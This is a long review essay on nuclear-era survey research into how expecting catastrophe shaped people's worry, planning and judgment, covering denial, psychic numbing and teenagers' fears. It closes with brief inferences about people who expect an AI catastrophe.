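# How expecting catastrophe affects personal planning and judgment: nuclear-era evidence and what it suggests about AI

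## The nuclear-era surveys and the terms needed to read them

From the early 1960s to the end of the 1980s, psychologists, pollsters and economists studied how people lived under the threat of nuclear war. Most of this work examined how believing the world may end within your lifetime affects the way you live and think. A person might save less, put off having children, lose sleep, join a protest movement, or carry on exactly as before. People now ask the same thing about artificial intelligence, because some AI researchers and forecasters see a serious chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. Very few studies have measured how expecting an AI catastrophe affects people. There are far more nuclear studies, and they are probably the nearest precedent, because nuclear war is also a man-made danger that could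 reach everyone and that nobody has yet lived through at full scale.

The nuclear studies are uneven. Researchers used "fear" to mean several things, and many surveyed whoever was easiest to reach. Two surveys from the same year can look contradictory when their questions were about different things.

### Two waves of research

The first wave of surveys followed two confrontations between the United States and the Soviet Union, over Berlin in 1961 and over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reports that the share of Gallup respondents who thought another world war likely within five years rose from 19 percent in August 1959 to 53 percent in September 1961. Two psychologists, Sibylle Escalona and Milton Schwebel, ran separate surveys of children and teenagers after the Berlin crisis. They used different methods, but both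 found many children who expected the bomb to go off, according to The Harvard Crimson (1984).

In *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat* (1964), Escalona wrote that uncertainty about mankind's future had a "corrosive and malignant influence" on children's development, a conviction she had formed from preliminary observations. She also thought that professionals should put preventing nuclear war ahead of studying its psychology.

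Public interest then fell sharply. The historian Paul Boyer (1984) reports in *From Activism to Apathy* that 64 percent of Americans named war as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did in 1965, after which war dropped off the list. Research on young people lapsed too. The psychiatrist William Beardslee (1986) reviewed the work on children in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* and found that most of it dated from either the early 1960s or after 1980.

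Beardslee himself helped start the second wave. In 1978 he and John Mack gave students in the Boston area an open-ended questionnaire, and by 1980 they had answers from 1,143 students in three cities. Within a few years other researchers had questioned young people in Finland, Canada, New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the Soviet Union, among other places. *Entwicklungspsychologische Perspektiven in der Friedensforschung*, a German paper on developmental psychology and peace research, dates the two peaks the same way. It also says that studying the usual question with the usual instruments has limited promise.

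The second wave ended with the Cold War. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, mapped the articles published since 1987 and found that most appeared either around the end of the Cold War or between 2020 and 2024. So the psychological studies come mostly from periods of alarm, when nuclear war was in the news, and they provide fairly little evidence of how the same people felt five years later.

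### Beliefs, feelings and actions

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the social psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. Her division into beliefs, feelings, and actions is the most useful way to sort the findings. Beliefs cover how likely people think a nuclear war is, what they imagine it would look like, and whether they expect to survive it. Feelings cover the emotions people report and the nuclear policies they prefer. Actions are either political, such as writing to a representative, or aimed at survival, such as building a shelter. Fiske notes that people's beliefs, feelings, and actions roughly agree on most issues but did not on nuclear war.

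Suppose a pollster telephones a bus driver in Ohio in 1983. She puts the chance of a nuclear war in her lifetime at one in three and is sure that it would kill her. She says she "hardly ever" worries about it, but when the pollster asks how the thought of it makes her feel, she says frightened. She would like both superpowers to freeze their arsenals. She has never signed a petition, and last spring she took out a twenty-five-year mortgage.

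Researchers could get the facts right and still describe her in three different ways, depending on what they measured. A survey limited to beliefs would record that she sees about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. A survey limited to how often people worry would count her as unconcerned. An economist with only her bank records would find no sign that she expected the world to end.

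Four terms distinguish such answers. *Expectation* is the probability that a person gives to an event, whether stated in a survey or shown through choices. It must be tied to a time period. In April 1963, by Smith's figures, 24 percent of Gallup's respondents thought a world war likely within five years, but only 5 percent thought it likely within one. The questionnaires that Kause and colleagues catalogued cover the next 10, 20 or 30 years or the respondent's lifetime. They also differ in whether they cover nuclear war anywhere or a war involving the respondent's own country, so their percentages cannot be compared directly.

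*Worry* is how often or how strongly a person reports being troubled by the event. The bus driver's expectation is high, but her worry is low.

*Salience* is how often an issue is on a person's mind. It can rise while expectation falls, as it did during the Cuban crisis. The National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed people in small Illinois communities in the spring of 1962 and returned to two of them between October 27 and November 4. According to Smith, the share who had thought about "the atomic bomb or fallout" in the previous week rose from just over a quarter to 65 percent. Yet 45 percent said the Cuban situation had made war with Russia less likely, while 28 percent said more likely. The dates explain part of this, since the two governments reached their agreement on October 28 and many of the interviews presumably came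 after it. Still, the 65 percent can't be read as the share of people who expected a war.

*Political efficacy* is the belief that one's own or collective political action can change the outcome. It is separate from any belief about survival. For example, Fiske found that antinuclear activists typically thought that a nuclear war could be prevented but that nobody would survive one.

### What a survey can show

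How far readers can rely on a survey figure depends on four features of the survey's design, the first of which is who answered. In a probability sample, researchers choose people by chance from a whole population so that they can generalize from the result. Jerald Bachman's team surveyed American high school seniors this way. Each year from 1976 to 1982, it chose about 130 schools in 48 states by a three-stage procedure and questioned between 16,662 and 18,924 students. A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to reach, such as the students at one school or the people on one mailing list.

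Escalona's pilot studies show how a convenience sample can mislead. She asked 311 children from the New York area about the future, and 70 percent of them brought up war or peace. But the share who discussed war ranged from 39 percent in the poorest groups (leaving out one very pessimistic group from Harlem) to 100 percent in the upper-middle-class groups. About a third of the questionnaires came from each of three broad social levels, a split that depended on which schools, camps and community centers took part. A different mix would have given a different overall percentage. Escalona drew no general conclusions from the material, "not even about New York City".

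Surveying more people from the same places does not fix this. Beardslee and Mack surveyed over a thousand students, but Beardslee still called their results preliminary and their sampling unsystematic.

A second weakness he named was that their questionnaire dealt only with nuclear matters, so the students knew what the investigators were interested in and may have answered accordingly. It also could not show how nuclear war ranked against other worries. Later researchers tried to hide the subject. In California, John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor included nuclear war in a list of 20 worries and asked about it directly only later in the form. In Finland, Tytti Solantaus and colleagues mailed a 108-item health survey that asked young people to write down their three main fears before any structured question about war. Escalona had similarly asked children in 1962 only what the world might be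 like in ten years.

Small changes in a survey question can change the answers a lot. The NORC interviews took place at the end of the most dangerous week of the Cold War. When interviewers asked people what had bothered them or been on their minds most in the past week, 41 percent mentioned Cuba. When they asked the same people what worried them most, without specifying a week, 23 percent did. When they asked which events of the past six months had most affected them and their families, 7 percent named national or international politics of any kind. A researcher could conclude that the public was terrified or indifferent, depending on which figure they used.

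Fiske warned her colleagues about false consensus bias, the tendency to assume that other people share one's attitudes. Most people who chose to study nuclear war were troubled by it, and she thought they might inadvertently exaggerate how much it disturbed everyone else. A questionnaire that covers only nuclear war makes that mistake easier.

The third feature is whether the researchers measured the same people more than once, which most did not. Bachman surveyed a new class of seniors each year, so his surveys show how classes differed, but not whether any particular student grew more afraid. The NORC study is a rare exception for adults, because its interviewers had asked the same people many of the same questions in the spring, before the crisis. Two of its weaknesses are that NORC re-interviewed only 547 of the 1,126 people it had first questioned in the two communities, and that those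 communities were the best-off and worst-off of the original four.

It is hard to tell cause from effect with a single survey. Fiske cites work by Michael Newcomb in which people with more nuclear anxiety also had lower self-esteem and used more drugs. The anxiety may have made them vulnerable, but as she points out, it is equally possible that people who were already vulnerable became preoccupied with the bomb.

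The last distinction is between effects that people report and behavior that somebody observes. To say whether the threat of nuclear war has changed your plans, you have to imagine your life in a world without the bomb. Beardslee listed other reasons why a teenager in the early 1980s might feel gloomy about the future, including the economy, changing families and disillusionment with politics, and a respondent can hardly separate these on a form. He also noted that young people reported being affected by their worry, but that nobody had studied the effect itself. In the NORC interviews, which also relied on self-reports, 11.5 percent said that they had done, or not done, something because of Cuba, and only about 4 percent of the whole sample reported doing anything connected with safety or survival. Savings and votes are closer to observed behavior, but they don't show people's reasons.

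### The 2026 map of the research

The Kause study gives the best overall picture of how researchers have handled these problems since the Cold War. The team, which includes Fiske, searched two large databases of scientific articles in early 2024. They had 18,505 results after removing duplicates, read 398 articles in full, and kept 256, published between 1987 and January 2024. The study is a systematic map, which counts and classifies studies without pooling their results. It starts too late to cover the first wave or most of the second, so its percentages describe the last years of the Cold War research and what came after.

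Only 57 of the articles, or 22 percent, used samples representative of the general population. Another quarter used convenience samples of adults, and about the same number used university students or similar groups. It is unfortunate that only nine articles, or 4 percent, studied activists, because people who had organized their lives around preventing a nuclear war are the closest counterpart to those who now work on preventing an AI catastrophe.

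Measurement was even weaker. A validated scale is a set of questions that researchers have tested to check that it measures what they intend. Kause and colleagues found that 22 articles used such scales for beliefs, 10 for actions and 8 for feelings. The rest mostly used new questions or borrowed ones of unclear quality. The categories also differ between studies. Fiske's 1986 review treats support for a nuclear freeze as a feeling, while the 2026 map lists a question about it among the measures of action.

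After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the public health researcher Abanoub Riad wanted to measure nuclear anxiety among Czech students. He could not find a reliable, tested questionnaire, so he adapted items from Cold War ones (Association for Psychological Science, *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*). He surveyed almost 600 students. Like most of the older surveys, his collected answers at only one point in time.

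The field never had much of a research community to fix these problems. Of the 483 authors in the map, 404 had published only one article on the subject, and the 256 articles appeared in 145 different journals. Psychologists wrote much of the work around the end of the Cold War, while political scientists and scholars of international relations have written most of the recent work, on topics such as public approval of using nuclear weapons. Zia Mian, one of the map's authors, says in Princeton SPIA's *Renewed Interest in People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the team found very few recent studies of worry, anxiety or activism. Most of the evidence on those subjects still comes from the 1980s surveys.

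The map covers only peer-reviewed articles in English, so it leaves out raw polling data. Kause and colleagues also excluded work on clinical mental health conditions, such as depression, partly because earlier reviews had not covered it and partly because their search terms were not designed to find it. They recommend a separate review of this work. For now, anyone who wants to know whether the fear of nuclear war made people ill has to read the individual studies.

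## Why most adults who thought nuclear war possible seldom worried about it

In the early 1980s, a typical American adult thought nuclear war was a real possibility, expected to die if one happened, and rarely worried about it. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) called this a "peculiar failure of response" and counted it as part of the nuclear danger. Researchers have disagreed about whether it was a failure. Some thought people had suppressed their fear. Others thought people felt little fear, or did not quite believe the probabilities they gave pollsters.

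### What adults believed and felt

Fiske's review is the fullest account of how adults thought about nuclear war. In a telephone survey she and two colleagues ran in Pittsburgh, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average. People in a Chicago sample put it at one in two. Gallup's national figures from 1983 look lower, partly because they cover only the next ten years. About a quarter of Americans called a nuclear war in that period very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely, and a quarter fairly likely. The rest called it very likely or had no opinion.

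These expectations had not risen since the 1950s. In 1954 the average person gave even odds of another world war, and most people assumed that it would be nuclear. But in the early 1950s, 68 percent thought that the military would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage, and people talked to interviewers about food shortages and morale after an attack. By 1983, about 70 percent rated their own chances of survival as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s.

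These adults' images of nuclear war were bleak but vague. The Pittsburgh respondents gave about twice as many abstract descriptions as concrete ones. They also spoke more of ruined buildings than of injured people, whereas Hiroshima survivors talk almost entirely about human suffering.

When interviewers asked what emotions a nuclear war brought to mind, people named fear, terror and worry. Yet most said they seldom thought about nuclear war and worried little from day to day. Women sometimes reported more anxiety than men, and college students more than their parents, though Fiske suspected that some groups are more willing to admit it. About 77 percent favored a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, but most did nothing about the issue beyond expressing an opinion.

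Fiske opens her paper by describing a friend who has a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer and understands this, but seldom worries and carries on as usual. The friend stands for the average American, and the cancer for nuclear war. Some people would call her brave and others would say she was in denial, but we can't tell which from her behavior alone. Fiske adds that most people would be considerably upset by such a diagnosis, which is why calm about nuclear war seems to need explaining.

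The comparison leaves out timing, however. If a total risk *p* is spread evenly over *n* years, the yearly risk (the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before) is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). A one-in-three chance of dying of cancer within five years is about 8 percent a year, while a one-in-three chance of nuclear war over forty years is about 1 percent, so it is reasonable to worry more about the cancer. Still, 1 percent a year is more than a healthy forty-year-old's risk of dying from all other causes, so timing explains only part of why people seldom worried about nuclear war.

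### Lifton's case for numbing

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought people still had the fear but had stopped feeling it. In a published conversation with Carroll about the war in Ukraine, he defines psychic numbing as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel".

Lifton's argument, as Boyer sets it out, begins with the Hiroshima survivors Lifton interviewed, who had deadened their feelings in order to carry on. Lifton then claims that people who anticipate a nuclear war are in a similar position. People normally cope with the thought of death by expecting to live on in some way, such as through their children, their work or nature. Nuclear war threatens all of these at once. In his view, people can't face that loss, so they push the knowledge away, and their apparent calm is suppressed fear. Lifton told the interviewer in Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* that awareness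 of the danger was never eliminated and "simply became outside of awareness".

Lifton's argument is weakest where it extends from survivors to everyone else, because the survivors had lived through an atomic attack and most Americans had only read about one. Boyer mentions one incident that fits Lifton's view. When the power failed across the Northeast on November 9, 1965, many people immediately assumed that a nuclear war had started, although war had by then fallen far down the public's list of urgent problems. The incident shows that the idea came to mind easily, but not that people had been suppressing a fear of it. Someone who hears a noise at night may think of burglars without having repressed a fear of them.

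Boyer objects that numbing cannot explain why public concern rose and fell so sharply. Concern fell after 1963, even though the United States carried out more nuclear tests, now underground, in the five years after the test ban treaty than in the five years before it. Boyer attributes this decline to apparent progress in arms control, the loss of visible reminders, enthusiasm for nuclear power, the reassurance of deterrence theory, and the Vietnam War. In a 1969 Gallup poll that asked for the country's two or three most important problems, 63 percent mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent the danger of nuclear war.

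Boyer still accepts some role for numbing, but he thinks politics and culture sometimes encourage it and sometimes work against it. Lifton also says that officials can encourage numbing and protest movements can break it, and his paper *Beyond psychic numbing* found hope in growing public awareness. With these additions, the theory can fit the rises and falls in worry. But then numbing explains only why worry is generally low, because political events explain the changes.

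### The strongest argument for denial

*Hope and the Denial of Stress in the Nuclear Age* (Breznitz, 1986), published in the same Institute of Medicine volume as Fiske's review, makes a better case for denial. Adolescents seem seriously worried about nuclear war, and adults less so. Breznitz infers that the adults must have known about the danger and worried about it when they were younger. He thinks it unlikely that they have since learned anything that would justify worrying less, so some active process must have reduced the worry, and he considers denial the best candidate. Adults also have a motive for denial, since it is hard to commit to a career and children while picturing inevitable doom.

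Breznitz describes denial as a series of fallback positions. People first deny that the danger concerns them. When they can no longer believe that, they deny that it is urgent, and then that it could hurt them. If the evidence rules out all three, they deny responsibility, saying that nothing they do would change anything. Breznitz thought most of the world's informed citizens had reached this last stage. They were not denying the facts, since they could describe a nuclear war and put its chance at one in three.

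He treats denial as only sometimes harmful. He cites a study of heart attack patients in a Boston hospital, in which those who denied what was happening to them were more likely to leave alive. But he also cites research in which 40 to 50 percent of people with cancer sought help much too late because they feared what they would find out.

Breznitz compared different people rather than the same people at two ages, so he did not securely rule out other explanations. Many of the children Escalona questioned in 1962 brought up war and were adults by 1986, which helps his case, but nobody had gone back to see whether those children had become calmer. Adults could also have become calmer without denying anything. A forty-year-old in 1986 had lived through the Berlin and Cuban crises without a nuclear war, which is modest evidence that the danger was smaller than it had felt.

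"Denial of responsibility" is an even bigger problem, because it is the same belief that Fiske calls low political efficacy. "I can't change this" is denial only if it is false or the person believes it because it is comforting, and for most individual citizens the belief was close to true. Breznitz concedes that there were very few data beyond self-reports and calls some of his ideas speculation.

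### Can anyone test for denial?

The general theory is very hard to test. If we treat reported worry as fear and reported calm as suppressed fear, no survey answer can be evidence against the theory. Breznitz also expects frightening information to deepen people's denial, so a failed attempt to alarm them would fit the theory too.

Researchers have tried to measure denial with questionnaires. Kause and colleagues describe one scale on which people count as deniers if they are overly optimistic about the human capacity to deal with nuclear weapons. Someone with a considered trust in deterrence might well get a high score. Another scale, for psychic numbing, includes questions about whether people discuss their feelings about nuclear war or block them, but people who have blocked those feelings completely cannot report it.

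*Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students* (Rabow, Hernandez and Newcombe, 1990) found that, among 288 students in the United States, Britain and Sweden, women reported more concern and less denial than men. Such results are hard to interpret because the men may have been suppressing more fear or may have had less of it.

Lytle and Karl (2020), in *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, measured "nuclear apathy" in two online surveys of American adults, one of 2,050 people in spring 2018 and one of 1,479 that summer. Two of the scale's three items are about avoiding news of nuclear threats and preferring to ignore the possibility of an attack. The third, that there is not much one could do to save one's own life in an attack, is a belief about survival and may be correct. Apathy fell with age. In the spring survey, the predicted score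 on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.52 for an eighteen-year-old and 0.37 for an eighty-year-old. If people deny the threat more as they take on adult commitments, scores should rise, at least through early adulthood. But the older respondents had lived through the Cold War, so the difference may reflect their generation rather than their age.

"Numbing" can also mean, more narrowly, insensitivity to large numbers of deaths, which is easier to test. In experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that this form of psychic numbing was among the mechanisms that increased support for nuclear strikes. The finding concerns how people judge the deaths of others in a hypothetical war, so it isn't evidence that they have suppressed their own fear.

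Low worry on its own is not evidence of denial, but better tests are possible. Lifton (2025) describes trauma as anxiety that alternates with numbing. If ordinary citizens are numb in the same way, researchers who question the same people repeatedly should see them alternate between anxiety and numbness. Researchers could also look for signs of fear that people do not report, such as a racing pulse when something reminds them of the bomb. If calm people showed none of these signs, that would count against Lifton and Breznitz. Fiske wrote in 1986 that the essential study, with in-depth interviews of a representative sample, apparently had not been done. Therapists had found deep fear of nuclear war in some people, but those people were not typical of the public.

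### A remote issue that nobody feels able to change

Fiske explains this infrequent worry without assuming any hidden fear. Most people pay little attention to politics and do little about it beyond voting. They seldom worry about nuclear war because, like other political issues, it seems abstract and is rarely on their minds, and because they don't think their own actions would affect it.

If Fiske is right, people should worry more when nuclear war is constantly in the news, and those who think they can help prevent it should worry more than everyone else. The evidence mostly supports both predictions. People thought about nuclear war more after a 1983 television film about it, though the effect faded within weeks. Antinuclear activists, who strongly believe they can influence politics, sometimes report more worry than other people but less hopelessness. Boyer's history also fits, because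 concern fell when the reminders disappeared rather than when the arsenals shrank.

Much of the explanation must be that nuclear war rarely came to mind. Powerlessness can't fully explain the lack of worry, because people worry a great deal about illnesses they can't influence. Breznitz suggests that the threat is easy to deny because people have other things to think about, such as interest rates and diets, and because the bomb threatens everyone equally and so has little bearing on everyday social life. But these reasons would explain the lack of worry just as well if people weren't denying the threat and just seldom thought about it.

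Fiske also argues that staying calm is not irrational if people are right that their activism would have no effect. Whether calm is reasonable is a separate question from what causes it. She doesn't claim to know whether they are right, because she thinks nobody can say whether citizen action helps to prevent a nuclear war.

### Numbers that are not firm beliefs

The one-in-three figure may also reflect little real belief. Many people who are asked for a probability in a poll have never thought of one, so they pick a number that sounds sensible. Since that number played no part in their thinking before the interview, there is no reason to expect that it worried them.

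In two surveys, Lytle and Karl asked people to rate how likely they were to be affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes, on a slider from 0 to 100. The average was about 44 in both surveys, roughly what Fiske reported for the Cold War, and the most common answer was exactly 50. Some people no doubt meant even odds, but others may have chosen 50 because they had no idea.

The answers also fit poorly with how long people had left to live. The predicted estimate was 50 percent for an eighteen-year-old and 33 percent for an eighty-year-old. These figures imply a yearly risk of just over 1 percent for the eighteen-year-old, who had about sixty years left, and more than 4 percent for the eighty-year-old, who had about nine. Probably few people in either group had worked out the yearly risk their answer implied, though older people may have thought the danger almost four times as great.

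The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, argues that people can become so absorbed in a story about doom that they say they believe it when they don't. He judges belief by the quality of the evidence people cite and by whether they act on what they say. In an international Ipsos poll in May 2012, 8 percent said the apocalypse would come that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Few seem to have worried much about it or taken out loans they didn't expect to repay.

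In Lytle and Karl's data, the numbers people gave for risk predicted what they said they had done and would do about the threat, which suggests the numbers meant something. Moving from the bottom to the top of the risk scale was associated with a rise in how much effort people said they had put into thinking about an attack and preparing for it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rise was 0.47 in the spring survey and 0.40 in the summer one. People who gave higher numbers were also more likely to say that they would discuss the threat or put together an emergency kit.

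However, all of these were answers to the same questionnaire. The only behavior the researchers observed directly was clicking on links to more information, which between 20 and 24 percent of people did. In the spring survey, stated risk made no clear difference to clicking after adjustment for age, apathy and other characteristics. In the summer survey, people who gave higher numbers clicked less. Clicking is a weak test, and someone who has already read about fallout may not want more information. Savings would be a better test. On this evidence, the numbers reflect something about how people see the danger but are too rough to treat as considered forecasts.

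### The same expectation with different feelings

Averages don't show how differently people feel about the same danger. The psychologist S. B. Hamilton and colleagues at Colorado State University sorted people by their general stance toward nuclear war. Fiske describes five of these types, based on evidence she calls preliminary.

| Type | View of nuclear war | Feelings reported |
|---|---|---|
| Romanticist | Human goodness will prevent it | Little worry, anxiety or thought |
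| Hedonist | Highly probable, so enjoy life now | Strong personal impact, but only moderate worry and anxiety |
| Altruistic fatalist | Quite possible and not preventable, so work for the good of humanity in the meantime | Low personal impact and anxiety |
| Deterrentist | Moderately probable; strong arsenals help prevent it | Some worry and anxiety |
| Disarmist | Disarmament is the way to prevent it | The most thought, worry and anxiety |

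Of Hamilton's types, romanticists are easy to explain because they don't expect a war. Hedonists and altruistic fatalists both take the danger seriously, but hedonists say that it affects them strongly, while fatalists say that it hardly does. Expectation alone therefore doesn't determine how people feel. Fiske would predict the fatalists' reaction, since they think nothing can be done, although Breznitz would say that they are denying responsibility. Kause and colleagues report that few later studies used Hamilton's types, so it is unclear how common each one was.

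*The possibility of nuclear war*, a questionnaire study of 67 women and 49 men, comes closer to testing the explanations against each other. It used a model by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, in which emotion depends on how a person appraises a threat and then copes with it. In the study, appraisal meant how likely people thought a nuclear war was and whether they believed citizens could make one less likely.

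People who thought nuclear war more probable were more distressed, which is evidence that they meant their estimates. People who believed that citizens could make a difference were also more distressed, as Fiske's view would suggest. Distress was lower among people who trusted political leaders and among those who coped by distancing, which means detaching oneself from a problem and playing it down.

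Six of the study's eleven hypotheses received at least partial support, and the results for the other five were significant in the opposite direction. Surprisingly, people who made more use of escape-avoidance, which means wishing a problem away and trying not to face it, reported more distress. If avoidance numbed people, they would have reported less. People who used positive reappraisal, which means looking for some good or personal growth in a bad situation, also reported more distress.

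Distress may have led these people to try everything, including avoidance, or avoidance may not work. Lifton could reply that the distancers are the numb ones, not the people who know they are avoiding the subject. The sample was small and better educated than the public, and the researchers advise caution. Even so, Fiske's explanation has the most direct support of the three. Numbing may describe some people, but nobody has shown that it describes most.

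### What this suggests about people who expect an AI catastrophe

Apart from a remark by Levy, none of this work concerns AI, so applying it to people who expect an AI catastrophe requires inference. Suppose a software engineer says there is a 40 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in her lifetime, but she sleeps well, pays into a pension and is planning a kitchen renovation.

If Lifton is right, her calm is misleading. We would expect her to avoid news about AI risk, or to become anxious when something makes the risk feel personal, and frightening her further might only make her shut down more.

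On Fiske's view, the engineer worries little because she seldom thinks about AI catastrophe and doesn't believe she can affect it, not because she is suppressing fear. She would probably worry more if she took a job in AI safety, even if her estimate stayed at 40 percent, because she would think about the subject every day and have some hope of making a difference. Researchers could check this by comparing how much people inside and outside the field worry when they give the same probability.

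The engineer may also not firmly believe her 40 percent estimate. Levy suspects that some people who talk about their "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe, enjoy the idea without believing it. He thinks it is too soon to judge the experts, and he offers no data on either group. Living normally is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe her own number, because at 40 percent the engineer still has a 60 percent chance of needing her pension. A better test would be to ask her how likely a catastrophe is within five years and within twenty, and check whether her answers are consistent.

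## How many children and teenagers feared nuclear war

Breznitz's argument that adults were in denial depends on adolescents having been seriously worried about nuclear war. Many were by the early 1980s, but the share of young people who expressed concern in surveys ranged from a fifth to nine-tenths, depending on the country and the question.

### The first surveys

Escalona wanted to know whether children would bring up the nuclear danger without prompting, so she avoided directly mentioning war or politics in her questions. She asked what the world might be like in ten years, how the children would like it to be different, and what they would ask for if they had three wishes. Many described robots, flying cars and trips to the moon, and nearly all wished for a long life and lots of money.

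Many of the 70 percent who brought up war or peace wrote about how countries might learn to get along. Of those who mentioned war, 35 percent thought a destructive war very possible, and some of them thought it certain. That would be roughly a quarter of all the children in the study. One 12-year-old wrote, "Maybe there will be no such thing as a world." Escalona's team used four versions of the questionnaire and collected some answers in the summer of 1962 and others between October and the following February, so her figures mix calm months with the Cuban crisis.

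*Nuclear Issues and Student Anxiety*, a Canadian thesis on peace education by Dawn Schell (1986), describes Schwebel's survey of more than 3,000 students, from third grade to the first year of college, around the time of the Berlin and Cuban crises. Schwebel asked them directly whether they thought there was going to be a war, whether they cared and why, and what they thought of fallout shelters. Almost half expected a war in their lifetimes and feared a nuclear disaster. Students who knew more about the effects of nuclear weapons were more likely to be afraid, but the better informed were also more optimistic about peace.

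Schwebel asked children about war directly, whereas Escalona left them to bring it up themselves. Schwebel's figure therefore mainly measures whether children expected war, while Escalona's 70 percent is closer to a measure of how readily it came to mind. So the higher figure doesn't mean that the New York children were more frightened.

Escalona also hypothesized that the nuclear threat affected how children grow into adults. She argued that children learn to be adults largely by copying them, and that most adults responded to the threat in front of children with either evasion or despair. She also argued that teenagers mature partly because adult life looks attractive, and that it would look less attractive if the future seemed disastrous. Her questionnaires did not test these ideas.

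### The questionnaires of 1978 to 1980

The second wave of research began after the American Psychiatric Association set up a task force in 1977 to examine the psychological effects of nuclear developments. According to The Harvard Crimson, Mack and Beardslee guided the task force's surveys of high school students in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore. Students surveyed in 1978 wrote short essays in reply to open questions, while those surveyed in 1979 and 1980 filled in a form whose answers the researchers could count.

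The essays were often bleak. Asked what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, one student wrote that "all that comes to mind is the world's final demise". Another began with clouds, pipes, smokestacks and red warning lights, which sounds at least partly like a power plant. The researchers asked about both nuclear power and nuclear weapons, so a gloomy answer is not always evidence that a student feared war.

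Most of the 1,143 students were concerned about at least some aspect of the nuclear threat, and some were afraid. Most of the 1980 group thought nuclear war was possible, and a substantial minority thought it likely. About 40 percent of all the students had become aware of the threat by age 12, usually through the media or school rather than from their parents. Very few had taken an active position on it.

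To avoid hearing only from the most interested students, Beardslee and Mack had everyone in a classroom fill in the questionnaire. But their sampling was unsystematic, and the questionnaire asked only about nuclear issues. So the results are good evidence that some teenagers vividly feared nuclear war, but they don't reliably show how common that fear was.

Others used the same flawed approach on a larger scale. In 1982, according to The Harvard Crimson, Educators for Social Responsibility gave out thousands of similar questionnaires at a "Day of Dialogue", and a student at Newton North High School collected answers from 950 schoolmates.

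### The best American evidence

Bachman's data came from Monitoring the Future, a large yearly survey of a probability sample of high school seniors, which avoided most of these problems. Between 77 and 85 percent of the students in the chosen classes took part, and the survey asked about nuclear war as one of several national problems, so the subject did not stand out.

One question was how often seniors worried about the chance of nuclear war. The share of boys who answered "often" rose from 7.2 percent in 1976 to 31.2 percent in 1982, while the share who answered "never" fell from 19.9 percent to 4.6 percent. Beardslee reports a similar change among girls.

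Students also rated how much they agreed that "nuclear or biological annihilation will probably be the fate of all mankind" within their lifetimes. Between 1976 and 1982, the share who agreed or mostly agreed rose from 23.1 to 35.3 percent among boys and from 20.2 to 36.0 percent among girls.

Between 1976 and 1982, the share of boys who often worried about nuclear war more than quadrupled, while the share who expected annihilation rose by about half. In 1976, three times as many boys expected annihilation as often worried about nuclear war, much like the adults in Fiske's review, who thought a war quite possible but seldom worried about it. By 1982, the two shares were almost equal. A later analysis of the same surveys, *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, separates students who were concerned from those who despaired.

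These figures weaken Breznitz's argument that calm adults must have suppressed an earlier worry. The boys in the class of 1976 were in their late twenties when he wrote, and fewer than one in ten of them had worried often, so most had no frequent worry to suppress.

The annihilation item is hard to interpret because it combines nuclear war with biological disaster and concerns the death of everyone. A student who expected a nuclear war that many people would survive should have disagreed with it. By Beardslee's figures, only slightly more than 15 percent of seniors disagreed in 1982, which leaves about half who neither clearly agreed nor clearly disagreed. That year, most seniors also agreed or mostly agreed that the human race "has come through tough times before and will do so again".

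Some students probably agreed with both statements. A teenager can tick a box saying that annihilation is probable without having concluded that humanity is doomed, just as an adult can tell a pollster "fifty percent" without having worked out a forecast. Because the wording stayed the same, the change in answers over time is more informative than the answers in any one year.

### How the question changed the answer

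By the mid-1980s researchers had surveyed young people in many countries. The table shows six results that Beardslee reviewed.

| Who answered | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 356 high school juniors in the Chicago area, 1983–84 | A general question about problems facing the world | About 20% raised nuclear war or nuclear energy |
| Male high school seniors across the United States, 1982 | How often they worried about nuclear war, among other national problems | 31% said often |
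| 917 Swedes aged 13 to 15 | To rate a list of common teenage worries | 42% gave nuclear war as their greatest worry |
| 876 secondary school students in New Zealand | Questions only about nuclear issues | 50% expected more armaments or a world war |
| 6,851 Finns aged 12 to 18 | To write down their three main fears | 81% named war |
| 293 children at two Soviet summer camps, 1983 | To rate a list of worries | Almost 90% found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing or very disturbing |

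The Finnish figure in the table is four times the Chicago figure, but the two are not directly comparable measures of fear. The Chicago students were talking about the world's problems, whereas the Finns were listing their own fears and had three chances to mention war. The Finns also named "war", which need not mean nuclear war. Still, Finnish teenagers may well have been more afraid, because Finland has a long border with Russia.

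The Finnish survey is still among the strongest of the international studies. Solantaus and her colleagues used standard sampling methods, 81 percent of the young people replied, and the form was mostly about health. The survey's most useful result comes from comparing the hopes and fears that young people listed on the same form. Only about a third mentioned peace among their three main hopes, and work came first. From the hopes alone, war would seem a minor concern in Finland. Solantaus found the difference between the hopes and fears paradoxical and suggested that peace may have meant little to young people beyond the absence of war.

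A list creates a different problem, because it reminds people of worries they might not have thought of. Young Swedes ranked nuclear war above the death of a parent among their worries. Yet only 24 percent said they thought about nuclear war at least once a week, and 26 percent thought one would definitely or probably happen in their lifetimes. Californian teenagers who answered an earlier version of the questionnaire were about twice as likely to expect a nuclear war, but they ranked it below a parent's death and bad grades. People can therefore rank a danger high on a list while thinking it fairly unlikely, perhaps because they rank it partly by how terrible it would be.

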